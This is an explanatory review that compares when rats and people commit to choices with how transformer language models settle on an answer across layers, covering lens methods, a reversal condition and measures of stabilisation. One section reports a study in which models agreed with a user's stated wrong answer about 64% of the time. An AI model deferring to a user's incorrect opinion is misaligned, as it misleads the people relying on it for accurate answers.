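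The frontal orienting fields may commit early while activity in the striatum can still change with new evidence, but the data allow other explanations. An earlier analysis of the same frontal recordings suggested that activity in this region indicates which side is ahead in an all-or-nothing way. It would then look settled even if the evidence behind it was still accumulating. DePasquale and colleagues accept that further experiments are needed to tell these accounts apart.

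The samples are also small, with 68 neurons from the frontal orienting fields and 48 from the striatum, and no more than five recorded at once. The two sets came from different rats, and 38 of the 48 striatal neurons came from a single animal. Some of the contrast could therefore reflect differences between rats, and the study can't show that activity in one region still wavers after activity in another region of the same brain has settled.

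Bondy and colleagues could have seen this, because they recorded a median of 2,888 neurons at a time, from up to 20 regions in each of three rats. In some sessions they played the same 54 sequences of clicks repeatedly. When repeats of a sequence ended in the same choice, any variation between them had to come from inside the rat.

The strength with which a region's activity favoured one side varied about as much between repeats as it did over the course of an average trial. But the regions varied together. A single shared pattern explained 40% of this variation, almost four times as much as the next pattern, which was no larger than chance would produce. The inferred times of commitment also varied together across regions. Around the time of commitment in the motor cortex, the signals across the brain that predicted the choice stopped growing, even when the rat didn't move until hundreds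 of milliseconds later.

This is better evidence for one shared commitment than the earlier study is for several separate ones, but it doesn't show where commitment starts. The motor cortex led the other regions by about 100 milliseconds on average, but the regions where commitment was easiest to detect also gave the earliest times. The model predicts this pattern from differences in signal strength, so part of the lead may come from a clearer signal. The influence of the clicks also did not end consistently at the times inferred from the other regions, which makes those times less trustworthy.

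The two studies don't directly conflict, because regions may waver to different degrees while a decision is forming and still settle together. The ten regions Bondy and colleagues focused on did not include the frontal orienting fields, so the contrast between those fields and the striatum still needs to be tested by recording both in the same animal.

### Confidence and contrary evidence

In the click task, the rat stops using clicks from either side once it has committed. People can be more selective after making a choice, giving less weight to new evidence that contradicts it, which is a form of confirmation bias.

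Not every refusal to change one's mind is a bias, though. Let L1 be the strength of the evidence before the choice and L2 the strength of the evidence after it, both as logarithms of the odds, with positive values favouring left. An ideal observer adds them. A biased one gives contrary evidence a weight w below 1:

L = L1 + w L2

Suppose L1 is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for left, and L2 is −3, or odds of about 20 to 1 for right. The ideal observer ends up at −1 and switches to right. An observer with w = 0.5 ends up at +0.5 and stays with left, which is a mistake. But if L1 had been 4, even the ideal observer would have ended up at +1 and stayed with left. A confident person may therefore change their mind less often because their initial evidence was stronger. To show a bias, an experiment has to separate the effect of stronger initial evidence from that of a lower weight on later evidence.

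Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) tried to do this in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. People watched moving dots for about a third of a second, chose left or right and rated their confidence. They then saw a second sample of dots and made a final choice. The second sample always moved in the same direction as the first, so ignoring it could only make their final choice less accurate.

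The researchers first raised confidence without raising accuracy. They increased the share of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15% and added enough dots moving in the correct direction to keep the task equally hard. Confidence went up by only 2.4 percentage points on average. But the people whose confidence rose more tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69 across 28 participants.

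In a second experiment, the researchers fitted drift-diffusion models to the speed and accuracy of the final choices. High confidence gave the first choice a head start, which could be reasonable. But it also biased people by making them accumulate supporting evidence faster and contrary evidence more slowly.

A third experiment looked for the same effect in the brain, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Rollwage and colleagues trained a program to predict people's choices from their brain activity during the first sample, then applied it to their activity during the second. After a confident choice, supporting evidence moved the program's prediction further toward the direction the dots were moving, but the accumulation of contrary evidence was "largely abolished", and the prediction barely changed.

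The word describes an average, and people still reversed some of their confident choices. Both samples moved in the same direction, so contrary evidence only ever followed a wrong answer. This is a weakness in the design, because trials on which someone is confident and wrong may be unusual in other ways, such as a lapse of attention that continues into the second sample.

### Evidence that the brain encodes but doesn't use

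Contrary evidence could lose its influence because the brain encodes it poorly or because later stages use it less. The final answer would look the same either way. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in simulations, then used brain recordings to distinguish the two explanations.

Thirty people saw a sequence of twelve discs at different positions and estimated the centre of the range the positions came from. After the sixth disc, they judged whether that centre lay to the left or right of a reference line. Discs shown soon after this judgement had more influence on the final estimate when they were consistent with it.

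In another condition, instead of making a judgement halfway through, people got a cue that indicated the correct side 75% of the time. The cue produced the same kind of bias, but a weaker one. So some of the bias may come from having an answer in mind, and choosing that answer oneself seems to strengthen it.

Park and colleagues measured how much information brain activity contained about each disc, and how much of that information carried over into the person's estimate. The parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, encoded contrary discs precisely, but this information contributed less to the estimate than the information it encoded about supporting discs. They conclude that the bias arises when the brain reads out the evidence, not when it encodes it.

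The two results are compatible, even though Rollwage and colleagues report that contrary evidence was hardly processed and Park and colleagues report that the brain encoded it well. Rollwage and colleagues trained their program to predict choices, so its output tracked the state of the decision and could stay flat while visual areas still registered the direction of the dots. If so, the contrary evidence is still in the brain after a confident choice, and a person might be able to use it with deliberate effort. Park and colleagues suggest this possibility, but they didn't ask participants to try.

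### When contrary evidence counts for more

People don't discount contrary evidence in every setting. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalysed nine datasets totalling 176 participants and about 82,000 trials. On each trial, people saw eight coloured shapes, judged whether the average colour was red or blue, and rated their confidence. Their confidence depended more on the shapes that conflicted with their answer than on those that supported it.

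Boldt and colleagues attribute this to where the colours lie on the scale from red to blue. People are most sensitive to differences near the boundary between the two categories. In a display that is red on average, the bluish shapes are usually closest to that boundary, so they get extra weight. In a follow-up experiment, 32 people judged identical purple displays against blue ones in some blocks and red ones in others. Moving the boundary this way changed how the same colours affected confidence.

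The opposite happened with the dots, where adding motion in both directions made people more confident, as if they gave too little weight to the extra contrary motion. The results may differ because leftward and rightward dots are two separate quantities, so a person can attend to one and neglect the other, whereas each shape has a single colour somewhere between red and blue.

The reanalysis doesn't contradict the bias after a choice, because all eight shapes were on the screen before people answered. Contrary evidence seen before a choice can lower confidence and so make a later reversal more likely, but the same evidence might do very little if it arrived after a confident choice.

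## Treating layers as time: what the comparison assumes

Researchers could say when a rat had committed to a choice because the clicks, the brain activity and the choice were all timed on the same clock. A forward pass has only an ordered series of layers. Describing it in the same terms assumes that layers can stand in for moments, that the margin works as a decision variable, that attention supplies the evidence, and that some layer acts as a bound. Each assumption is partly true, but each also fails in ways that affect what "fixed" can mean.

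### Layers as moments

The best support for treating layers as time comes from brain recordings. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They ran the same words through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and worked out when each layer's vectors best predicted the patients' brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region towards the front of the brain, deeper layers best predicted later activity. For words the model predicted correctly, the correlation between layer number and the time of best prediction was 0.85. The middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex, showed no clear order.

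Hu and colleagues also found that measures of how a model's readings change from layer to layer helped predict people's accuracy and response times, beyond what the final output could.

The order of the layers resembles the order of events in some people's brains. But several groups of layers in GPT-2 XL peaked at the same delay, so a layer doesn't correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds. Following a story is also a different task from choosing between two answers.

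The two processes also differ in how long they can run. A person can watch the dots for longer when the motion is weak, whereas a standard 48-layer model applies all 48 layers to every token, however hard the question. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes an exception, a model that estimates in advance how much a layer could change the vector and skips layers that would change it little. Skipping layers can shorten a pass, but it can't give a hard question more layers than the model has.

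The drift-diffusion model also applies the same rule at every moment, while each layer of a language model normally has its own weights, so layer 30 may be able to do something that layer 10 can't. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar work over more layers, in smaller steps. If that holds generally, it is better to compare two models at the same relative depth, such as halfway through, than at the same layer number.

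### The margin, the evidence and the bound

In the basic drift-diffusion model, x is the whole state of the decision, so two trials with the same drift and the same x have the same chances of each outcome, whatever happened earlier. The margin captures only part of the language model's state, because it is a single number computed from a vector of thousands. Chicago may lead by the same amount in two vectors when only one of them encodes that the question is about a seat of government. Later layers could then produce Springfield from that vector and Chicago from the other. Describing the rat recordings also took two numbers rather than one.

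No new evidence arrives during a forward pass. Attention resembles the clicks in that it brings in information from the rest of the prompt, but the whole prompt is present from the start. A late layer receives only what was already there or what earlier layers computed from it. Some of what decides the answer, such as the fact that Springfield is the capital, comes from the model's weights. The closest human case may be the late reversals that Atiya and colleagues found when people had only their memory of the dots to draw on.

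The pass has no counterpart to the noise term either. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the same prompt produces the same margins every time, so random steps can't explain a reversal within a pass.

The idea of a bound is the hardest to apply to layers, because an ordinary language model has no part built to compare the margin with a threshold. Even with a lead of 20 at layer 15, layer 16 still runs. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal write of a "hard decision layer", which suggests that a particular layer settles the decision, but the later layers run regardless. Engineers can add a stopping rule from outside, as early-exit methods do to save computation.

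Any lock-in must therefore be learned. If later layers preserve a large lead, they do so because training gave them weights with that effect, and they may not do so on every prompt.

### The condition for a reversal

The additive rule makes it possible to state exactly what a reversal takes. Let d(k) be everything that layer k adds to the vector at the last position. In a model with L layers, the final vector is

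h(L) = h(l) + d(l + 1) + … + d(L)

Most current models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, s, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let v be the difference between the two answers' rows, u(A) − u(B), with those gains multiplied in. The final margin is then

m(L) = [v · h(l) + v · d(l + 1) + … + v · d(L)] / s(L)

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) splits the output scores into contributions in the same way, with one scaling factor shared by all of them. That factor is positive, so it can't change which answer is ahead. If A leads at layer l, the final answer is B exactly when

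v · d(l + 1) + … + v · d(L) < −v · h(l)

In words, the later layers together have to add more for B than A's current lead.

Suppose Springfield leads by 6 with twelve layers to go, with all values measured on the final scale. If each layer subtracts 0.4 from that lead, Springfield wins by 1.2. If each subtracts 0.6, the lead reaches zero after ten layers, Chicago moves ahead at the eleventh, and Chicago wins by 1.2. The dividing line is 0.5 per layer, so a small, steady pull that would be easy to overlook at any single layer can decide whether the answer flips.

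The condition describes a pass that has already run but can't predict a new one, because what each later layer adds depends on the vector it receives. If an experimenter reduces Springfield's lead by 7 at layer l, the later layers receive a different vector and may add something different, so the final margin could fall by more than 7 or by much less.

Normalisation also affects the margins at intermediate layers, because a reading at layer l uses that layer's own scale, s(l), rather than the final one. Suppose Springfield's margin is 6, the scale then doubles, and the remaining layers add nothing for either city. The final margin is 3, although no layer has favoured Chicago. So a margin can shrink just because the vector grew, but rescaling can't change its sign.

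### Why late reversals are harder

The residual stream vector usually grows. The original Transformer normalised it after each addition, but as *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) explains, most modern language models normalise only the copy that each step takes as input, not the stream itself.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √l after l layers, so a layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. An output of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, but only about 6 degrees after 80.

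Training could make up for this by giving later layers larger weights, but Figliolia and Millidge point out two obstacles. Most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Each layer also works from a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't include the stream's length for the current token, so the layer can scale its output to match that length only on average.

Csordás and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The size of each layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Outputs in much of the first half tended to point against what was already in the stream, while those in the second half tended to reinforce it.

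This doesn't rule out late reversals, because the reversal condition depends on the lead, not on the length of the stream. If the stream grows tenfold through additions that favour neither city, Springfield's lead before normalisation stays the same, and the same opposing push still overturns it. A reversal gets harder if the lead grows with the stream and the outputs of later layers don't grow as much. Csordás and colleagues' averages also cover every direction in the stream, and a layer that mostly reinforces what is already there can still subtract from one answer. In their tests, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but these layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction as earlier ones did.

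Growth may also be useful. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the learned gains in 16 models change with depth along a shared path in about 99% of their dimensions, and interprets the growth as a code for a layer's depth.

Some recent models don't follow the additive rule. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models in which each layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs. A layer can give almost no weight to an early output that favoured Chicago, so later outputs don't have to outweigh it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that puts Transformer blocks in groups of four and keeps ordinary addition inside each group.

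The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead carry several parallel streams and mix them between layers:

X(l + 1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

Each row of X is one stream, F is the layer, and A, B and C are mixing weights. Each row and column of B sums to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. The layer's output is then added to that total with a positive weight, so a version of the reversal condition still holds for the sum of the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly, so the measuring tools may need more work.

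### Comparing models with neural dynamics

If training produces lock-in, the model might tend to recover from disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for this tendency in Llama 3.1 8B using methods from neuroscience. They treated the residual stream at the last token as a moving point and followed it through all 32 layers on 1,000 text samples.

The point moved further per step in later layers, and the distance increased most steeply in the last third of the model. This is compatible with the smaller late contributions that Csordás and colleagues found, because they measured contributions relative to a growing stream, while these distances are absolute. The vector's direction changed less from step to step as the pass went on.

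Fernando and Guitchounts then reduced the stream to a two-dimensional map and "teleported" the state, replacing the vector at a chosen layer with one built from another point on the map. After teleports at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return towards its usual course. It often ended up far away after teleports at layer 0, and the effect was even larger at layer 31. Layer 31 is the last layer, counting from 0, so almost no computation remained to correct the disturbance.

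They compare the recovery to an attractor, a state towards which nearby states converge. But the recovery is weak evidence that the model locks in a particular answer, because the test used a single prompt and tracked the path on the map, not the predicted word. Paths from different texts also follow a broadly similar course on the map, so a state could return to the usual path and still produce a different answer.

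*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint from October 2026, compares brains and models more directly. It builds on the finding by Luo and colleagues that a rat's brain activity shifts from input-driven to autonomous dynamics around commitment. The method fits a linear rule,

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

where x is the state and u the input. The input-driven share is the fraction of the variation in the next state that u alone can explain. The autonomous share is the extra fraction that the current state explains once u is known. Whichever share is larger gives the system its label.

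In rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region that tracks value, the autonomous share was 0.73 and the input-driven share was 0.10. The autonomous share also dominated in the other two neural datasets, one of which was Luo and colleagues' recordings. In all five language models, which had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, the input-driven share dominated. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.56, while the autonomous share ranged from 0.26 to 0.33.

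According to the preprint, this label depends on how many dimensions the input has. The first analysis described the brain's input with two numbers and the models' input with eight, and a richer description can explain more. When the input was cut to two dimensions in the two models that could be rechecked, the input-driven share fell from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, and both models became autonomous-dominated. The orbitofrontal label didn't change when its input went from two dimensions to eight. The original difference held when both the brain and the models had eight dimensions, but the brain's eight numbers were all built from one task variable, while the models' eight summarised the text.

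A bigger limit for treating layers as time is that the comparison tracks time in the models across token positions at a fixed depth, not across layers. The author also tried to measure persistence across layers, meaning how slowly a disturbance dies away, but drew no conclusion because the method is unreliable on chains in which each stage feeds only the next. It gave about 0.5 on a simulated chain whose true persistence was zero.

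A control experiment in the same preprint isolates the effect of architecture better. It compared three kinds of recurrent network, which have loops, with three kinds of feed-forward network, which don't, all trained on a version of the click task until they were equally accurate. As a group, the recurrent networks showed a larger rise in persistence at commitment. The two groups separated cleanly only when the task included a silent delay before the answer. When the evidence ran to the end of the trial, only one of the three recurrent designs showed a larger rise than any feed-forward design.

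That result suggests that both the wiring and the need to hold a choice matter. A rat that commits early has to keep its choice until it can move, but a model has to keep its answer only until the final layer. A stack of layers can still pull different states towards the same end point, but it has no loop to sustain an answer.

### Three measures of when an answer is fixed

"Committed" has no standard meaning for a stack of layers, so three separate measures are more useful. Let y be the answer that a model with L layers gives to a prompt in an ordinary forward pass.

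**Stabilisation depth** is the smallest l such that y is the leading answer at every layer from l to L. In the five-layer example from the first section, it is 4. Hu and colleagues' "time to decision" is similar, but follows the correct answer instead of the model's final answer. Their printed formula takes the largest qualifying layer, which would always be the last one if the model ends up correct, but their description implies the smallest. Measuring stabilisation depth requires only a lens and an undisturbed pass.

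The **evidence cut-off** for a given part of the prompt is the smallest l such that, for every k from l to L, altering or blocking that part from layer k onwards leaves the answer at y. In a related test, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at a given layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Such interventions are the closest counterpart to the test of whether rats still used the clicks. But as with the patch at "Russia" in the first section, passing the cut-off doesn't mean the answer is settled.

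The **intervention cut-off** is the largest l at which any intervention in a stated set changes the answer from y. The set has to specify the size, direction and position of the changes. Without limits, the cut-off is always the last layer, because an experimenter who can overwrite the final vector can produce almost any answer. Size should be measured relative to the length of the vector being changed, since a change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one.

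An invented 40-layer model shows how far apart the three can be. Leads are measured on the scale of the final margin. Springfield moves ahead by 1 at layer 18 and stays ahead, so the stabilisation depth is 18. Layers 19 to 24 each add 1 to its lead, using information that attention brings from "Illinois", and the lead peaks at 7. Because Chicago is the more familiar name, layers 25 to 40 gradually remove 4.5 in total, leaving a final lead of 2.5.

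Assuming everything else stays the same, blocking "Illinois" from layer 22 onwards leaves only three of the six additions. The margin then ends at 1 + 3 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the answer is Chicago. Blocking it from layer 23 onwards leaves four additions, so the margin ends at 0.5 and the answer is Springfield, which puts the evidence cut-off at 23.

Suppose we push the vector towards Chicago by enough to shift the lead by 1, and each later layer adds another 0.2 in the same direction. A push just after layer 32 shifts the lead by 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 in total, enough to overturn the final lead of 2.5. A push just after layer 33 shifts it by only 2.4. The intervention cut-off is therefore layer 32 for this push, but layer 40, the last layer, for a push that initially shifts the lead by 3.

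| Measure | Layer in the invented model |
|---|---|
| Stabilisation depth | 18 |
| Evidence cut-off for "Illinois" | 23 |
| Intervention cut-off, push worth 1 | 32 |
| Intervention cut-off, push worth 3 | 40 |

The prompt can also stop mattering before the final answer takes the lead. For example, attention might copy everything useful from "Illinois" to the last position by layer 12, while the feed-forward steps don't move Springfield ahead of Chicago until layer 18.

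## When the leading answer stops changing

A model's stabilisation depth is the layer from which its leading answer stays the same. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that each model has a particular stabilisation depth, which does not change from one set of questions to the next.

### The hard decision layer

The researchers tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets, using 100 questions from each. Each question had four options, and the topics ranged from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. Every prompt ended with "The correct option is: (", so the next token should be a letter. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position and ranked the letters A to D by score, with rank 1 for the highest.

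They then took the letter that the model finally chose and traced its rank back through the layers. Let r(l) be its average rank at layer l over the 100 questions. While the eventual answer has no advantage, r(l) is about 2.5, the average of the four ranks. At the last layer it is exactly 1, because the top letter there is the answer. The hard decision layer is where the average rank falls furthest in a single step:

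hard decision layer = the l for which r(l − 1) − r(l) is largest

(The printed formula has the two terms the other way round, which would pick out the largest rise, but the description leaves no doubt about the meaning.)

Qwen3-4B fits the claim well. On QASC, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, the average rank of its eventual answer improves from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25. Accuracy, measured by taking the leading letter as the model's answer, jumps from 0.31 to 0.70 at the same layer. The remaining eleven layers change almost nothing, and accuracy ends at 0.72.

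In contrast, Llama-3.1-8B has its hard decision layer on QASC at layer 18, where accuracy is 0.59, but accuracy rises to 0.74 by the last layer. At least 15 of the 100 answers must have changed in between. The true number is higher, because a change from right to wrong cancels one from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong letter to another doesn't affect accuracy.

The ranks give a better count. At layer 18, the eventual answer's rank has a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Let n2, n3 and n4 be the numbers of questions on which the eventual answer is still second, third or fourth. The mean gives the first equation below, and the mean and standard deviation together give the second, since 100 × (0.62² + 0.42²) is about 56:

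n2 + 2 n3 + 3 n4 = 42

n2 + 4 n3 + 9 n4 = 56

Only three sets of whole numbers satisfy both, and each adds up to 35, 36 or 37. So on more than a third of the questions, a different letter led at the layer where Llama had supposedly committed. The same calculation for the other models on QASC gives the last column of this table.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy there | Final accuracy | Eventual answers not yet leading there, out of 100 |
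|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 17–22 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 30–38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 35–37 |

The study's captions are inconsistent about whether figures like 0.59 are the accuracy at the hard decision layer or an average over that layer and all later ones. If they are averages, accuracy at layer 18 itself was probably lower, and Llama revised more answers than the table suggests.

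The definition is part of the problem, because every model has a largest drop, even one whose answers settle a few at a time across all its layers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions, the average rank of Llama's eventual answers falls only from 2.72 to 1.97 at layer 18. That is less than half the distance to 1, and between 47 and 61 of the 100 eventual answers are not yet ranked first.

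The position of the layer varies less than the amount of settling that happens there. It stayed the same when the researchers offered three or five options, and in seven of eight comparisons it stayed the same after they fine-tuned a model on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, the graduate-level set, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18. How much revision follows that layer depends on the label format. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy on QASC rises from 0.57 at layer 25 to 0.77 at the end. With Arabic numerals, Llama's rises only from 0.68 to 0.71.

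The study suggests that engineers could remove the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 44% of Llama's, and keep competitive accuracy. But its own figures imply that Llama would lose about 15 percentage points of accuracy on QASC with ordinary letters.

### Answers in words

A letter only labels an answer, so the hard decision layer might mark when a model selects which letter to print. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied open questions instead, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Rana tested four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,256 facts with 62 possible answers.

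For each answer and each layer, Rana averaged the vectors from all the training questions to which the model gave that answer, right or wrong, to get the answer's centroid. Rana then tested whether the vector for a question about a new subject lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. This method doesn't use the output matrix.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this was true for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. All four models showed a similar jump within a single layer, 47–71% of the way through the model, so the abruptness is not just a product of the logit lens. But at the layer of the jump, 17–33% of questions, depending on the model, were still closest to some other answer. The share that matched later peaked at 86–94%, and questions with the same answer kept moving closer together for about ten more layers. The jump was also much smaller for sports (7–19 percentage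 points) than for countries, cities and languages (41–52).

The same Llama model jumps at layer 15 for these facts and at layer 18 for most of the multiple-choice questions. The layer varies more in ordinary text. *Darkness Visible* (2026) followed 204,800 tokens through a 12-layer model with the tuned lens and recorded the layer at which the correct token first took the lead. No layer accounted for more than 6.2% of tokens. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" leads from the first layer, while "second" doesn't lead until the last layer in a prompt about the speed of light.

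Some of this variation is related to the type of word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that when Llama-3-8B or Pythia-6.9B ends up predicting a word like "the", that word first leads at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs first lead closer to layer 20. Stabilisation depth follows a similar pattern. When a name spans several tokens, the first token takes the most layers to lead. For three-token answers in Pythia, the three tokens first lead at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

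Wrong answers tend to settle later than correct ones, but the link is too weak to flag individual answers as wrong. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured the correlation between late settling and wrong answers across several models and datasets. It was positive in 97% of cases but below 0.3 in 80% of them, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

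### Early guesses

Under the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia make up more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's leading predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of its final ones. Later layers replace about 80% of the first-layer predictions that are among these ten tokens, and nearly all of those that are rarer tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* calls this pattern "guess-then-refine".

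On the loosest definition, each replacement is a change of mind because one token was ahead and another won, but there are good reasons not to count them. At the first layer, little information from the rest of the prompt has reached the last position, so a lead for "the" mostly reflects how common the word is. That lead is more like a rat's lean before the first click than a choice. "The" is also not a competing answer to "Springfield", as "Chicago" is.

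The guess may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The raw logit lens gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. The researchers think the logit lens fails there, which is plausible given its record. But when a vector contains little information, the tuned lens can best match the final output by predicting common words. To test for this bias, they trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" still came second among the leading early predictions. This makes a simple training bias less likely, though they tested only one token.

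Even when the leading candidates are valid answers, the early lead can be a default. On multiple-choice questions, the models in the same study move the valid options to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of their layers, then settle which one ranks first. During that second phase, Pythia's leading letter keeps switching, with some bias towards A. When the task is to label a film review as positive or negative, "positive" stays ahead on average until the last layer. So when a model correctly labels a review as negative, its leading answer has often switched from one valid option to the other, but the early lead for "positive" was a default and didn't come from anything in the review.

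### A measure of changing one's mind

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of common words by comparing only two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Let m(l) be the margin of the correct answer over the tempting one at layer l, let L be the last layer, and let m* be the lowest margin anywhere in the pass. Their change-of-mind score is

0, if m* ≥ 0

min(0, m(L)) − m*, if m* < 0

The score measures how far the model moved from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, up to the point where the two answers are level. Time to decision is the first layer from which the margin stays at or above zero, or L if there is no such layer.

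In the five-layer model from the first section, Chicago leads early but Springfield wins. The lowest margin is −1.8 and the final one is +3.1, so the score is 0 − (−1.8) = 1.8, and the time to decision is 4. The table adds two more invented passes.

| Margins at layers 1 to 5 | Course of the pass | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −1.8, −1.2, +0.9, +3.1 | Wrong answer leads, right answer wins | 1.8 | 4 |
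| −0.5, −1.8, −1.5, −1.0, −0.6 | Wrong answer leads throughout | 1.2 | 5 |
| +0.5, +1.8, +1.2, −0.9, −3.1 | Right answer leads, wrong answer wins | 0 | 5 |

The second pass gets a fairly high score without any reversal, because the wrong answer's lead shrinks. The third pass scores zero despite a clear reversal, because the model ends at its strongest preference for the wrong answer. The measure suits Hu and colleagues' question of whether models first favour an intuitive answer and then correct it. It can't show how often models switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

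They applied it to 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, on five text tasks. Two of the tasks were to name a capital city, one as an open question and one with two cities named in the prompt. The third was to name an animal's category, including animals such as the whale, which a model might wrongly call a fish. In the fourth, the model had to continue "The carpenter is a" after a sentence such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother", which gives a clue to the carpenter's gender that conflicts with the stereotype. The fifth was to judge whether a logical argument was valid, and some of the arguments had conclusions that conflicted with what people believe.

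Each task also included comparison items without a strong tempting answer. Time to decision was generally longer when there was a strong tempting answer. The change-of-mind score was generally higher too, except on the stereotype and logical argument tasks. On those two tasks, the right answer seems to have taken longer to settle without the wrong answer first building a bigger lead.

Model size affected whether the leading answer changed. When the question asked for a capital and a bigger city was a tempting wrong answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the bigger city at every layer on average, and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, favoured the capital at every layer. Only OLMo-2-13B, between them in size, switched from the city to the capital. Across the tasks, mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores, whether or not there was a tempting answer, and the largest models settled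 earliest. A reversal within a pass may therefore be typical of a model that can only just answer the question, since weaker models never reach the right answer and stronger ones don't start with the wrong one.

In the capitals task, Chicago's early lead could be another case of a model predicting a common word before it has used the question. The tempting answer was always the most populous city, whose name is usually the more common token. In the comparison items, such as Paris against Marseille, the capital was the more familiar name. If so, the model still switched between two plausible answers, but the switch is weaker evidence that it had treated Chicago as an answer to the question about Illinois.

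### Right answers that lose

Two studies describe late layers overriding a right answer, and both are less clear than they sound.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with and without an opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. To see when this happened, they read the scores of the four answer letters at each layer and rescaled them so the highest became 1 and the lowest 0.

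In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the right answer took the lead when the prompt left out the opinion, while the user's answer took the lead when the prompt included it and dominated from about layer 19. The model's hard decision layer is also at about this depth.

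The word "overridden" suggests that the right answer was winning and then lost. But Wang and colleagues note that when the opinion is in the prompt, the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer. The right answer leads in one pass and the wrong answer in another, on a different prompt. The opinion displaces an answer that the model would otherwise have given, which is harmful, but it isn't a change of mind within a pass. (When the opinion is first registered is a separate matter, which a reading of the leading answer can't settle.)

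The second case is counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete prompts like "The number of p's in apple is". The right count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers.

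Datta and colleagues conclude that the models work out the correct count and the last layers then suppress it. They used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts to track the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the right one. In Qwen, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points in the feed-forward step of the second-to-last layer, 9 in the attention step of the last layer and 8 in its feed-forward step. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward step. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones showed much the same pattern.

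The gap can widen even if the right count never led and never became less likely relative to the wrong one. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% at some layer and "2", the right count, a probability of 1%. Two layers later, probability has shifted from other words to numbers, and "1" has 60% and "2" has 30%. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 30, but the odds between the two counts are still two to one, so the margin hasn't changed. The right count is also thirty times as probable as before. The gap was bound to end up positive because the researchers chose prompts that the model got wrong.

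The classifier's accuracy in Qwen was lower at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, than at the end of the word, so part of the information may never have reached the position where it was needed. Activation patching gives some separate support for suppression, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the right count less likely. Overall, the study gives stronger evidence that the count is available somewhere in the model than that it was ever the leading answer.

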